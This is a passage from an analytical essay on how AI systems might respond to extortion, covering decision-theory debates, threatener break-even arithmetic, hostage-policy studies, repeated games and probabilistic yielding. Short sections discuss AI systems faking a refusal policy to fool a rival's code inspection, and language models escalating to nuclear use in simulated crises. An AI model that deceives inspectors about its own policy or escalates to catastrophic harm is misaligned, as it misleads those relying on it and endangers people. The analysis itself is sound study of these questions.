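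If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if the blackmailer predicts correctly more than about 99.9999% of the time. An FDT agent would also pay a less accurate blackmailer, so the two sides disagree only above this threshold. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

Defenders of FDT replied in the comments on Schwarz's critique. One argued that if the blackmailer is infallible, an FDT agent can never be in the victim's position, and that if she is fallible, such cases are too rare to outweigh the threats that a policy of refusal prevents. A commenter also quoted an argument from LessWrong that the person wondering how to respond might be a hypothetical version of the victim, whose answer decides whether the blackmail ever happens. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and could do nothing to make himself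 hypothetical.

This second reply is stronger for an AI that a rival can simulate. A faithful simulation would reason as the original does, and if it refused, the rival could drop the threat before making it. An AI might therefore be unable to tell whether it was facing a real threat or was a simulation whose refusal could prevent one. A human victim holding a threatening letter has much less reason for such doubt.

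Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better. A CDT agent facing the blackmailer loses $1, while an FDT agent facing her is ruined. FDT does better only if the comparison includes the threats an agent avoids because others know how it decides. Schwarz accepts that an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime should count these avoided threats, and he agrees that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average than purely selfish CDT agents. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well it performs across many decision problems, no matter how they arose.

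Someone choosing a defence against extortion is in the engineer's position. A policy of refusal is meant to influence whom rivals threaten, so a test that ignores how threats arise leaves out the policy's main benefit. This is a reason to adopt the policy, but it does not show that each refusal is rational in Parfit's sense.

The engineer still has to worry about rivals that penalise agents simply for using FDT. Schwarz notes that building an FDT agent would be unwise if someone gave bad options to FDT agents and good ones to CDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair, because their claim covers only problems in which the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in that problem, but a real rival could still create them.

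Schwarz also objects to what an FDT agent imagines when it compares its options. The agent considers what would happen if FDT in general gave a different answer, and so takes account of everyone who follows the theory. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist. Since he values existing even in misery, FDT recommends having children, and he has a much worse life than a CDT agent would.

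This kind of reasoning also lacks a full mathematical account. If a procedure returns "refuse", then supposing that it returns "pay" means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood. Schwarz knows of no good model for such suppositions. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a shorter presentation of FDT, acknowledges that a complete version would need a theory of them and a measure of how similar two algorithms are. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that an agent can manage without solving the general problem, because it only has to judge how a particular prediction would change if its own procedure gave a different answer. They say people do this fairly well.

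Applying these theories to extortion mainly requires estimating how often a rival would threaten an AI that refuses and how often it would threaten one that pays. This is easy if the rival runs an exact copy of the AI, but much harder if it has a rough model of similar systems, and then an error of a few percentage points can reverse the recommendation.

### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz would get the benefits of refusal by giving an agent suitable preferences and leaving its decision theory unchanged. In his example, Donald faces blackmail from Stormy. If Donald is so proud that he would rather see them both ruined than pay, CDT recommends refusing. If Stormy knows this, she has no reason to blackmail him. MacIntosh likewise holds that when making a commitment would serve an agent's aims but carrying it out would not, the agent should revise its aims so that it wants to carry it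 out.

This method also avoids Parfit's problem, because a proud agent that refuses is doing what it most wants at that moment. But someone has to decide how strong to make the pride. To refuse a demand for 10 when refusal will cost 100, an AI must dislike giving in by more than 90 units. If it dislikes giving in that much no matter who makes the threat, it will also refuse the gang that sends the same demand to everyone, whereas an FDT agent would pay that gang.

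Like a surrogate goal, pride is a deliberate change to an agent's values, but it does not reduce the harm when deterrence fails. If a threatener misjudges a proud AI and carries out the threat, the AI still loses the full 100, as measured by its original goal.

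## Checking whether refusal will deter a rival

A refusal policy can deter a rival that is still free to decide whether to make a threat. That rival weighs what it would gain if the target gave in against what it would lose by carrying out the threat if the target refused. The policy will not deter a rival that has already bound itself to act, because nothing that rival learns about the target will change its behaviour.

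### The threatener's break-even point

Let *q* be the threatener's estimate of the probability that the target will give in. In the 10/100/5 example, the threatener gains 10 with probability *q* and loses 5 with probability 1 − *q*, so the threat is worth making only if

10*q* > 5(1 − *q*).

This simplifies to *q* > 1/3, the one-in-three chance mentioned earlier. In general, if compliance would bring the threatener *g* and carrying out the threat would cost it *c*, it threatens only if

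*q* > *c*/(*g* + *c*).

This condition does not include the target's loss of 100. That loss matters to the threatener only because people usually give in more readily when they have more to lose. Under a refusal policy, the size of the loss no longer affects whether the target gives in.

The break-even point varies a great deal with the circumstances:

| Case | Gain from compliance | Net cost of carrying out the threat | Lowest *q* at which threatening pays |
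|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| Smaller demand | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| Cheaper harm | 10 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Follow-through earns a reputation worth 4 | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Target will retaliate for 20 | 10 | 25 | 71% |

The last row comes from a case in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, scaled to these units. Bob, whom Alice threatens, has his own button, which destroys $2,000 of her money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it once she carries out her threat, following through costs her $2,500 instead of $500. Retaliation makes refusal a much better deterrent, but if deterrence fails, Bob loses $11,000 instead of $10,000.

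These figures are for a threatener that always follows through. If it would back down half the time, its expected loss halves and it needs only a 20% chance of compliance.

Refusal keeps *q* below the break-even point only if the rival can verify the policy and bothers to do so. The break-even point must also be high enough to matter, which requires that carrying out threats leaves the rival worse off, even after counting what it gains from a fearsome reputation.

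### Verifying the policy

Every potential target has a reason to claim that it never gives in, so the claim alone is weak evidence. Suppose 80% of the AI systems a threatener meets would give in and 20% would refuse. If all of them claim they would refuse, the threatener should still put *q* at 80%.

Now suppose it can inspect each system first. The inspection always recognises a real refuser, but a fraction *f* of the payers also pass as refusers. Among the systems that pass, the share that would pay is

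0.8*f* / (0.8*f* + 0.2).

This falls below one third only if *f* is below 1/8, so the inspection has to expose more than seven in every eight bluffers to protect the real refusers. If the threatener loses only 0.5 by carrying out the threat, the inspection has to expose 79 in every 80.

Superintelligence could make such inspections more reliable. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* argues that an artificial general intelligence could bind itself just by altering its code. A rival that reads this code and finds a refusal policy learns something about what its threat would cause. The rival doesn't need an unusual decision theory to respond, because AI systems can make their actions depend on each other's source code for ordinary causal reasons, as DiGiovanni notes in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*.

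But a more intelligent target might be better at faking a refusal policy, which would raise *f*. The result depends on how well the rival can inspect compared with how well a payer can deceive it. Leskelä's doubts about reading large trained systems apply here.

### A rival that declines to look

Inspection may not be worth much to the rival. With the same mix of targets, if the rival threatens everyone, it gains an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 per target. If it could tell payers from refusers perfectly, it would threaten only the payers and gain an average of 8. It would therefore skip any inspection that cost more than 1 unit per target.

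A rival also has a strategic reason not to check whether its targets would refuse. If targets know that it checks and spares those who would refuse, those who would have paid have a reason to start refusing, and the rival's income could fall to 0. If they know that it will threaten them regardless, paying looks better, as it did for the firms facing the gang. DiGiovanni makes the more general point that updateless agents still have incentives to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this incentive, and may help a rival notice it.

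If a rival doesn't check whether its targets will refuse, an AI's safety depends on whether other targets refuse. In the original example, indiscriminate threats lose money if more than two thirds of them do. Each target that refuses then helps protect the others, but the rival may carry out a threat against it before enough others refuse.

### Cheap harm, spite and reputation

Ransomware shows how little compliance a threatener needs when harming each victim costs little. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion between states, describes the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which hit 230,000 computers in 150 countries. The attackers encrypted the victims' files and demanded $300 to $600 to restore them. After a week, only about 300 victims, or one in several hundred, had paid, for a total of $95,000. That is about 41 cents per computer, but software that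 spreads by itself can harm one more victim for much less.

Most of the victims had no refusal policy. They had little reason to think that paying would work, and the attackers made little effort to restore files. The book calls this a failure of assurance, because a target gives in only if it believes that doing so will prevent the harm. A rival that can't offer this assurance will have a low *q* even against targets that are willing to pay. Superintelligent threateners might be better at providing it, and refusal policies would then have to overcome a stronger incentive to comply.

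Spite lowers the break-even point in the same way. If the rival values the target's suffering at 4 units, its net loss from carrying out the threat falls from 5 to 1, and it needs only a 9% chance of compliance to break even. If it values the suffering at more than 5, it would inflict the harm without making any demand, so its announcement is no longer a threat as defined here and refusal can't deter the rival. Even a very capable system could have spiteful values.

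*Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively expects a reputation for carrying out threats to hurt the threatener in most cases, though mafia members and school bullies may gain standing from one. *The Commitment Races problem* is less optimistic about advanced AI. Some AI systems may have less to lose by making threats, because they are hard to retaliate against or do not believe that they live among other powerful agents whose opinion matters.

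### Evidence from hostage-taking

Government policies on ransoms are the closest we have to a large real-world trial of refusal. The United States and Britain say that they make no concessions to terrorist kidnappers, while several other governments reportedly pay. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. It used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which estimates the underlying rate of kidnappings and the dates at which it shifted. The paper found that concessions to kidnappers encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013.

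Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, an analysis for RAND, reports how often kidnappers in their data obtained concessions:

| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries known for concessions | 20.2% | 23.8% |

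Countries known for making concessions did so in fewer than a quarter of cases, and countries with a policy of refusal did so in about a tenth. If we use these rates as estimates of *q*, the difference changes the decisions of only some kidnappers. A kidnapper who would gain five times as much from a concession as he would lose from a refusal breaks even when *q* is 17%, so he would seize a citizen of a conceding country but not an American. He would seize either if the gain were ten times the loss, and neither if it were only twice the loss. This assumes that kidnappers know the rates and want only concessions.

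Many kidnappers want something other than ransom. *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), a university's account of research by Brandt and colleagues, reports that the United States had 84 victims after 2001, more than any other country. The researchers stressed that refusing to pay does not protect a nation from kidnapping, because terrorist groups also seize Americans and Britons for publicity. Sandler, the senior researcher, thought the American total would have been much higher if the government had paid ransoms.

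Jenkins is more sceptical about deterrence, because kidnappers may not know the policy, may not believe it, or may not care. A database at the University of Maryland lists 356 Americans whom terrorists or other armed groups kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. Remote tribal groups or lone individuals carried out 18 of these kidnappings, and they probably knew nothing of American policy. Others had reason to doubt the policy, since the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to get hostages out of Lebanon. Unknown perpetrators, apparently mostly criminal gangs, carried out 118 of the kidnappings, and a gang that wants cash doesn't care whether a government or a family pays it.

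Jenkins also discusses two studies whose findings conflict with those of Brandt and colleagues. In 2015 Loertscher and Milton, at the US Military Academy at West Point, found little sign that jihadist groups chose victims by nationality. The groups seemed mostly to take whoever was within reach. In 2017 Mellon, Bergen and Sterman, at the think tank New America, studied the cases of 1,185 Western hostages and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken.

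Both studies did find a link with what happened to hostages after capture. Loertscher and Milton calculated that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages but only 12% of other Western ones. Mellon and colleagues found that eight in ten European Union hostages held by jihadists came home, compared with one in three from Britain and one in four from the United States. Jenkins cautions that hostility towards the United States, which was at war in the region, probably explains part of this difference.

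The disagreement about deterrence is hard to settle because kidnappings of Americans averaged only eight a year, and nobody can observe how many there would have been under another policy. Location may also distort the comparison, since al-Qaeda's North African branch operated in former French colonies, where it could reach European victims more easily than American ones. The evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusal prevents it, and Jenkins himself thinks so. For example, Brazil's military government released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969. Within about 15 months, kidnappers had obtained 40 more for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one.

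Refusal can also divert threats to someone else, as happened in Argentina. When the government refused to give in, the guerrillas turned to companies, and their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. An AI's refusal could have the same effect if its owners or customers could still pay on its behalf. To protect them, the policy would have to bind everyone a rival might approach instead.

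Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions. In the United States families routinely pay ransoms, yet such kidnappings are rare because the police usually catch the kidnappers. Arrest is a cost of making the threat at all, whether or not the victim's family pays. If it adds an expected cost *k*, threatening is worthwhile only if

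*q* > (*c* + *k*)/(*g* + *c*).

If *k* is 4 units, the original threatener needs a 60% chance of compliance, and if *k* is 10 or more, it gains nothing even from a target that always complies.

These studies apply only partly to AI. A rival AI might check a target's policy far more carefully than a kidnapper would, which should make refusal more effective. But the kidnappers' other motives, such as a wish to impress third parties, have counterparts among AI systems, and closer checking would not remove them.

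### Evidence from repeated games

A rival can also discover a refusal policy by trial and error. Researchers have studied this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. In a common version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Extortion has a special meaning in this work. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) defines an extortion strategy as one that guarantees its user a surplus larger than the other player's by a fixed percentage. Here the surplus is what a player earns above the 1 point from mutual defection. If *x* is the extortioner's average score and *y* the other player's, the extortioner enforces

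*x* − 1 = χ(*y* − 1),

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. With χ = 3, an extortioner facing someone who always cooperates averages about 3.7 points a round and leaves the other player about 1.9. Two extortioners who meet each insist on the larger surplus, and the only way to satisfy both equations is for each to get a surplus of 0.

This kind of extortion backfires against *unbending* strategies, because the extortioner does best by setting χ to 1, which is a fair split. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) tested one called PSO Gambler, which researchers had found by machine learning, in simulated populations whose members interact with their neighbours. PSO Gambler's long-term share of the population stayed almost constant as the extortioners raised χ. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning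 dynamics* (2023) found that when an extortioner adjusts its strategy to seek higher payoffs, unbending players can lead it towards fairness.

These results support refusal in long relationships with a rival that learns from its own payoffs. Such a rival can find out that greed lowers its payoff without reading any code. Learning this may take many rounds, but the target loses only a few points in each. If a threatener can inflict a loss of 100 in a single encounter, the target has no such chance to teach it. Unbending players also reward a rival that becomes fair, which simply refusing to pay doesn't do.

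Some extortioners may not adapt. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* found that extortion can't be the end result of evolution within one population, partly because successful extortioners increasingly meet each other. Extortion does better when the two sides belong to separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it. AI systems that mostly threaten and AI systems that mostly receive threats might resemble two separate populations.

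### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can observe how AI systems respond to threats by having language models play both threatener and target. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing nuclear-armed states through 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides moved simultaneously. Each announced an intention and then privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention.

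Threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to actual strikes, and after only 18% of those that reached the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When models de-escalated, they only reduced their level of violence.

The models went on threatening each other even though none of them conceded. But the games didn't test whether a policy of refusal deters AI systems, because no player could prove in advance that it would refuse, and escalation could win territory even if the opponent never gave in. Payne notes that the few threats that did deter came from players who had already shown that they would follow through.

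His results also show that credibility discouraged aggression only when the players were credibly committed to something that made aggression unattractive. In games without a deadline, opponents trusted GPT-5.2's signals of restraint, took advantage of them, and beat it every time. When a deadline made defeat imminent, it escalated sharply, and it won 75% of its games with deadlines. Two copies of Claude found each other highly credible, but their game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also trusted each other, and neither went beyond nuclear signalling in a game that lasted 40 turns.

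Later work casts doubt on how much of this behaviour comes from the models themselves. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The AI players kept finding ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when the researchers gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could describe moves freely instead of picking from a list, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's games mattered. If the goal was responsible, a possible explanation from the formula is that an agent told to win gains more when its opponent yields.

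Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected far more data: about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios. Some of the models were newer than Payne's, but the data came from single decisions rather than games between models. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of escalation prompts.

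Even the language of the prompt can change a model's decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of nine rounds of escalation and asked for a decision in the tenth, varying only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

This inconsistency is a problem for any refusal policy that relies on a language model's ordinary behaviour. If an agent pays in only some runs, a well-informed rival will set *q* to the share of runs in which the agent pays. In the original example, an agent that pays in 40% of runs is worth threatening, even if it has sincerely announced that it never pays.

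Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that open-ended wargames should be used to expose failures in AI agents that influence decisions, and should not inform policy without a safety case that others can audit. In these games, a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result, so people can mistake a plausible story for evidence. A developer could still use such simulations to test whether its own agent keeps refusing under deadlines, rewording and repeated pressure, but they are much weaker evidence of how a real rival would respond. The models also date from 2025 and early 2026, and later ones may behave differently.

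### Rivals whose leadership changes

A rival may also forget what it has learned. *Iran and FDT*, an essay on Iran's record of refusal, argues that successive administrations with different preferences and little expertise on Iran set American policy. A new administration may persuade itself that Iran will give in this time, so Iran's past refusals lose some of their deterrent value every four to eight years. The essay adds that Iran's defiance looks irrational to outsiders, which makes the country seem more dangerous and encourages them to interfere in its politics.

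Suppose such forgetting means that each new administration begins with *q* above one third and abandons its threats only after carrying one out. A target that always refuses then loses 100 per administration, while one that always pays loses 10 per demand. Refusal is better only if the administration would otherwise have made more than ten demands, which over eight years is more than one a year.

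According to the reply to the essay, FDT was never meant for rivals like these, which don't simulate the agent. The reply says that the absolute rule against giving in comes from dath ilan, the fictional world in the story *planecrash*, and that the decision theory there is not FDT.

Iran's opponents have real interests at stake, and Iran has also refused less consistently than the essay suggests. According to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, after the Obama administration separated its nuclear demands and the related penalties from disputes about missiles and foreign policy. Iran could then expect some relief in return for a concession. An American official who knew this history would have had reason to think Iran might give in again, so Iran's later troubles don't show what happens to a state that reliably refuses.

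The argument about changing leadership still applies to AI, because developers replace their systems with new versions, and a new version may not know what earlier ones learned about a particular target. If it can inspect the target's policy, it can find out before making its first demand. Otherwise, the target may have to suffer a carried-out threat from each new version.

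## Refusing always or only with some probability

A target can leave threateners worse off on average without refusing every threat. In the 10/100/5 example, the threatener gains on average only if the chance of compliance is above one in three. A target that gave in to three threats in ten would stay below that level and, if threatened anyway, would sometimes lose 10 instead of 100. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this idea for bargaining, and others have since applied it to threats.

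### Unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who follows causal or evidential decision theory accepts $1, because $1 is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers $1. A responder who rejects everything below $5 will get $5 from any proposer who knows this. But if the proposer believes that the responder's fair share is $4.99 and offers that, both get nothing because of a one-cent disagreement.

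*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes that an agent accept a deal that is worse for it than the fair one only if the other side also does worse than under the fair deal. In its example, a four-round prisoner's dilemma, steady cooperation gives each player 12 points and steady defection gives each 8. The agent should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and its opponent 14, because accepting would reward the opponent for asking. It can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the opponent, because the opponent would have got 12 from the fair deal.

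Yudkowsky later added chance to this principle in *planecrash*, the same story that contains the absolute rule against giving in to threats. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly under 5/6. The proposer's expected payoff is then slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so it would have done better to offer $5. More generally, if the proposer would keep *k* dollars, with *k* above 5, the responder accepts with a probability slightly under 5/*k*, by a margin that grows as the offer gets worse.

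| Offer | Acceptance under the rule | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Acceptance by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% |
| $4 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 | 79% |
| $3 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 | 45% |
| $2 | 62% | $4.96 | $1.24 | 27% |
| $1 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 | 20% |

The last column comes from laboratory results. *Ultimatum game*, an online reference page on decision theory, compares them with the rule. People reject low offers much more often than the rule prescribes, so a proposer who offers them $3 expects only $3.15. The page suggests that this may make sense when some responders accept low offers more readily than others. If most responders accept $3 with 70% probability, the offer earns the proposer $4.90 on average, but a softer responder who accepts it with 90% probability raises that to $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is soft and the proposer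 can't tell which, offering $3 earns more on average than offering $5.

Other acceptance rates also discourage unfair offers. One reader of Samin (2024), *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, thought of accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. Under that rule, the proposer still does best by offering half, but the responder accepts a $4 offer only 40% of the time. Samin replied that Yudkowsky's rule has the responder accept as often as possible without making unfair offers profitable.

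When Yudkowsky proposed the rule, nobody had derived it from a formal decision theory. In remarks that appear in *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, he says it relies on theorems that ought to be true but that nobody yet has the framework to prove. The arithmetic doesn't depend on those theorems, but it does assume that the proposer knows the rule and responds to it.

### The game of Chicken

Samin applies the same method to the game of chicken. In his version, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, the one who goes straight gains 5 and the other loses 1. If both swerve, both get 0. He takes 2 as the fair payoff, because the drivers could average 2 each by tossing a coin to decide who swerves.

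Now one driver commits to going straight. If the other always swerves, the committed driver gets 5 and the commitment has paid off. If the other swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver expects

0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85,

which is less than the fair 2. The highest safe rate of swerving is about 97.1%. At 97%, the driver who might swerve loses an average of 3.97 against an opponent who has committed anyway, whereas a driver who never swerves loses 100.

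### Giving in to extortion less than one time in three

The fair outcome in extortion is that nobody makes a threat and both sides get 0. The target therefore has to keep the threatener's expected gain below 0. In the 10/100/5 example, this means giving in with a probability below one third. At 30%, the threatener expects 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5. If it makes the threat anyway and always punishes refusal, the target loses 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 100 = 73 on average. If the probability of giving in is just below one third, the target loses about 70, compared with 100 if it never gives in.

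The saving is far smaller than in Chicken because of what refusal does to the other side. The committed driver stands to gain 5 and lose 100, so a 3% risk of a crash is enough to spoil the commitment. The threatener stands to gain 10 and lose only 5, so the target has to refuse more than two times in three, and each refusal costs it 100. The same calculation gives very different results for other cases discussed earlier:

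| Case | Threatener's gain if the target yields | Threatener's loss if it refuses | Highest rate of yielding that deters | Target's loss if it never yields | Target's average loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 5 | 33% | 100 | 70 |
| Cheaper harm | 10 | 0.5 | 5% | 100 | 96 |
| Target retaliates for 20 | 10 | 25 | 71% | 110 | 39 |
| Chicken | 5 | 100 | 97% | 100 | 4 |
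| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% | $1,000,000 | $2,000 |

In the mechanical blackmail case, Yudkowsky and Soares's agent refuses outright, even when it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If she weighs her average gain against her average loss, the agent could pay 99.8% of the time and still make blackmail unprofitable for her. The more a refusal hurts the attacker, the less often the agent needs to refuse. If a ransomware gang loses almost nothing on each victim, its targets need to refuse almost every time to make the attacks unprofitable.

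These rates deter only a threatener that knows the target's policy accurately. A threatener that overestimates the chance of yielding by ten points still won't threaten a target that always refuses, but it will threaten one that yields 30% of the time. One reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post about using Yudkowsky's rule in working life, objected that publishing a chance of acceptance gives over-optimistic opponents an excuse to try their luck. In the original example, a target that yields 30% of the time saves 27 units on each threat that would have been made anyway, but it loses more overall than one that always refuses if its policy makes threats over 37% more frequent.

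Soft targets, which always give in, create the same difficulty here as in the ultimatum game. Suppose a threatener can't tell targets apart. If the rest always refuse, it gains from making threats only when more than a third of targets are soft. When the rest give in 30% of the time, it gains once about one in 21 is soft. If rivals may confuse an AI with weaker systems, the AI therefore has a reason to give in much less than a third of the time, or never.

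### What the target must know

To set a safe rate, the target needs to know what the threatener would gain from compliance and lose by following through. Suppose the threatener would gain 10 from compliance, and the target believes it would lose 5 by following through when it would really lose 0.5. Yielding 30% of the time would seem safe to the target, but it would give the threatener an expected profit of 2.65 per threat. The threatener therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much it would lose by punishing a refusal.

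A cautious target can assume the lowest cost it finds plausible. If the cost might be anywhere between 0.5 and 5, the target should yield less than 5% of the time, which leaves an average loss of about 96, hardly better than flat refusal. Samin recommends never giving in when the target knows nothing about the other side's payoffs. With partial information, the target should yield only as often as it can while still certain that its policy doesn't reward the threat.

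The payoffs must also include the threatener's other opportunities. Yudkowsky warned that selling only half as many paperclips to a buyer who offers an unfairly low price doesn't deter him if he can buy the other half next door on the same terms. An extorter can likewise repeat its demand. If the target decides at random, independently for each demand, and yields 30% of the time, an extorter that asks up to three times before doing any harm has about a 66% chance of succeeding.

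The obvious remedy, making one random draw and refusing every later demand, can block good deals in ordinary bargaining. A reader of Samin's post pointed out that the other side may return with a better offer because it has learned something new, and the target may be unable to tell this from a tactic. It is also unsafe to accept a bad first offer with some probability and, if it is refused, accept a fair second one. In a $10 split, a proposer who asks for $9, succeeds half the time and otherwise settles for $5 averages $7. Samin suggests rejecting early offers outright, explaining the policy, and randomising only once the other side has made its final offer.

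Finally, the method needs a standard of fairness. In plain blackmail, the standard is that no threat is made, but a rival with real interests, such as the firm planning to open a shop, may think it deserves a fee. Small disagreements about fairness waste little under Yudkowsky's rule. One critic argued that real disputes have so many dimensions that the two sides' standards could differ widely, and that the rule might then waste almost as much as never giving in, unless each side adjusted its idea of fairness. Adjusting it after repeated rejections could make an agent exploitable again. Samin answered that an agent dealing with a truly alien mind probably shouldn't adjust, and certainly not towards anything lopsided, which protects the agent from exploitation but doesn't reduce the waste.

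### A draw that the rival can check but not predict

Once a threat has arrived, a target that randomises has an incentive to cheat. It loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, so it would rather pay and claim that the draw came out that way. If its policy is to pay 30% of the time, a single payment doesn't reveal whether it cheated, whereas a target committed to always refusing would visibly break its policy by paying once. A rival that suspects cheating will expect the randomising target to pay far more often than 30% of the time.

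The rival therefore needs proof that the target obeyed the draw. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, discuss randomised agreements, such as two countries settling a dispute over a seaway partly by lot. They note that cryptographic coin flipping, in which neither side can fix the result, or a public source of random numbers can make it possible to check afterwards that the players followed the draw. An extorter might refuse to take part in a joint coin flip, so public numbers that appear only after the threat seem more practical for a target.

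*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author tried a less formal version on his employer. Before a performance review, he published his chances of staying in the job: 100% with the top rating, 90% with an average one, 70% below average and 50% if he was put on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. His boss never saw the roll. The author had offered to publish a hash of the random seed, a kind of digital fingerprint that would have let his boss check later that he hadn't swapped the seed, but his boss thought this unnecessary. The author worked in financial risk analysis, and a reader warned that colleagues elsewhere might have stopped trusting him.

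The extorter must also be unable to foresee the result of the draw. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, distinguish between learning an agent's probabilities and learning its actual move. If a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, its opponent gains nothing from knowing the probabilities but wins every game if it can foresee the move. Similarly, if an agent yields 30% of the time, an extorter that could foresee the draw would threaten it only when it was going to yield. The extorter would collect 10 each time and never have to punish anyone, whereas it would gain nothing by foreseeing the response of an agent that always refuses.

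Even if the draw is honest and unpredictable, rivals have little reason to study the policy. Kovařík and colleagues describe Alice, who can pay $2,000 to inspect a robot before lending it $100,000. The robot's owner knows that she will lend to an inspected robot if it is just trustworthy enough for her to break even on the loan, so he supplies exactly that robot and she never recovers the $2,000. Alice therefore stops inspecting and, because she can't trust an uninspected robot, stops lending. They prove that being able to learn an agent's probabilities doesn't help in any game where that agent can respond to the other player's move, as the target of a threat does. In the original example, a threatener that skips the inspection loses only 0.5 on average against a target that yields 30% of the time, compared with 5 against one that always refuses.

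### Rivals that look like stones

Samin would treat a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, even if the target could do nothing to change the stone's behaviour. One reader objected that anyone would swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards their car, or an animal too simple to model the driver. But if agents give way to unthinking things, a threatener gains by making itself look like one, or by never modelling its targets.

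Samin replied that by a stone he meant a player with rigid behaviour and known payoffs. An agent using UDT or FDT swerves for a natural boulder, because swerving doesn't bring more boulders, but it doesn't reliably swerve for one that someone launched expecting drivers to give way. *Ultimatum game* makes the same distinction. A player facing a robot designed to reject anything below $9 should offer it $9 at most 55% of the time, but a farmer shouldn't reject a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain.

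Where the demand came from therefore matters more than how the demander behaves now. Another reader of Samin's post suggested looking at who benefits, because an agent that turns itself into a rock for one encounter and then collects the proceeds is still an agent. The same applies to a company that sends customer service staff with no authority to negotiate.

Samin's position is stricter than the earlier calculation, in which a gang threatens every firm because 19 in 20 pay. In that calculation, an FDT agent pays 10 if its own refusal would influence nobody. Samin holds that FDT agents should resist even a threatener that committed itself because agents in general give way, without studying FDT agents in particular. A single firm that yielded just under a third of the time would lose 70 on average instead of 10, and it would get something in return only if its policy affected what gangs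 decide to do.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) shows how hard this condition is to meet. A reader of the post argued that refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one. If most rocks were former extorters in disguise, targets would learn to suspect them all, and the disguise would stop working. The author found this plausible but saw a possibly fatal flaw in his own account. A target could make an exception for rivals that turned themselves into rocks before they knew about the exception. It could not have encouraged those rivals, and it would spare the target the harm. But if targets reason this way, a rival can win by committing itself without first checking how targets would respond.

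## When the threatener has committed too

The case for refusal has so far mostly assumed that the threatener looks at the target's policy before deciding what to do. But a threatener can also commit to carrying out its threat before it looks. If the target has committed to refusing, the threatener then inflicts the harm even though both sides would have preferred any other outcome.

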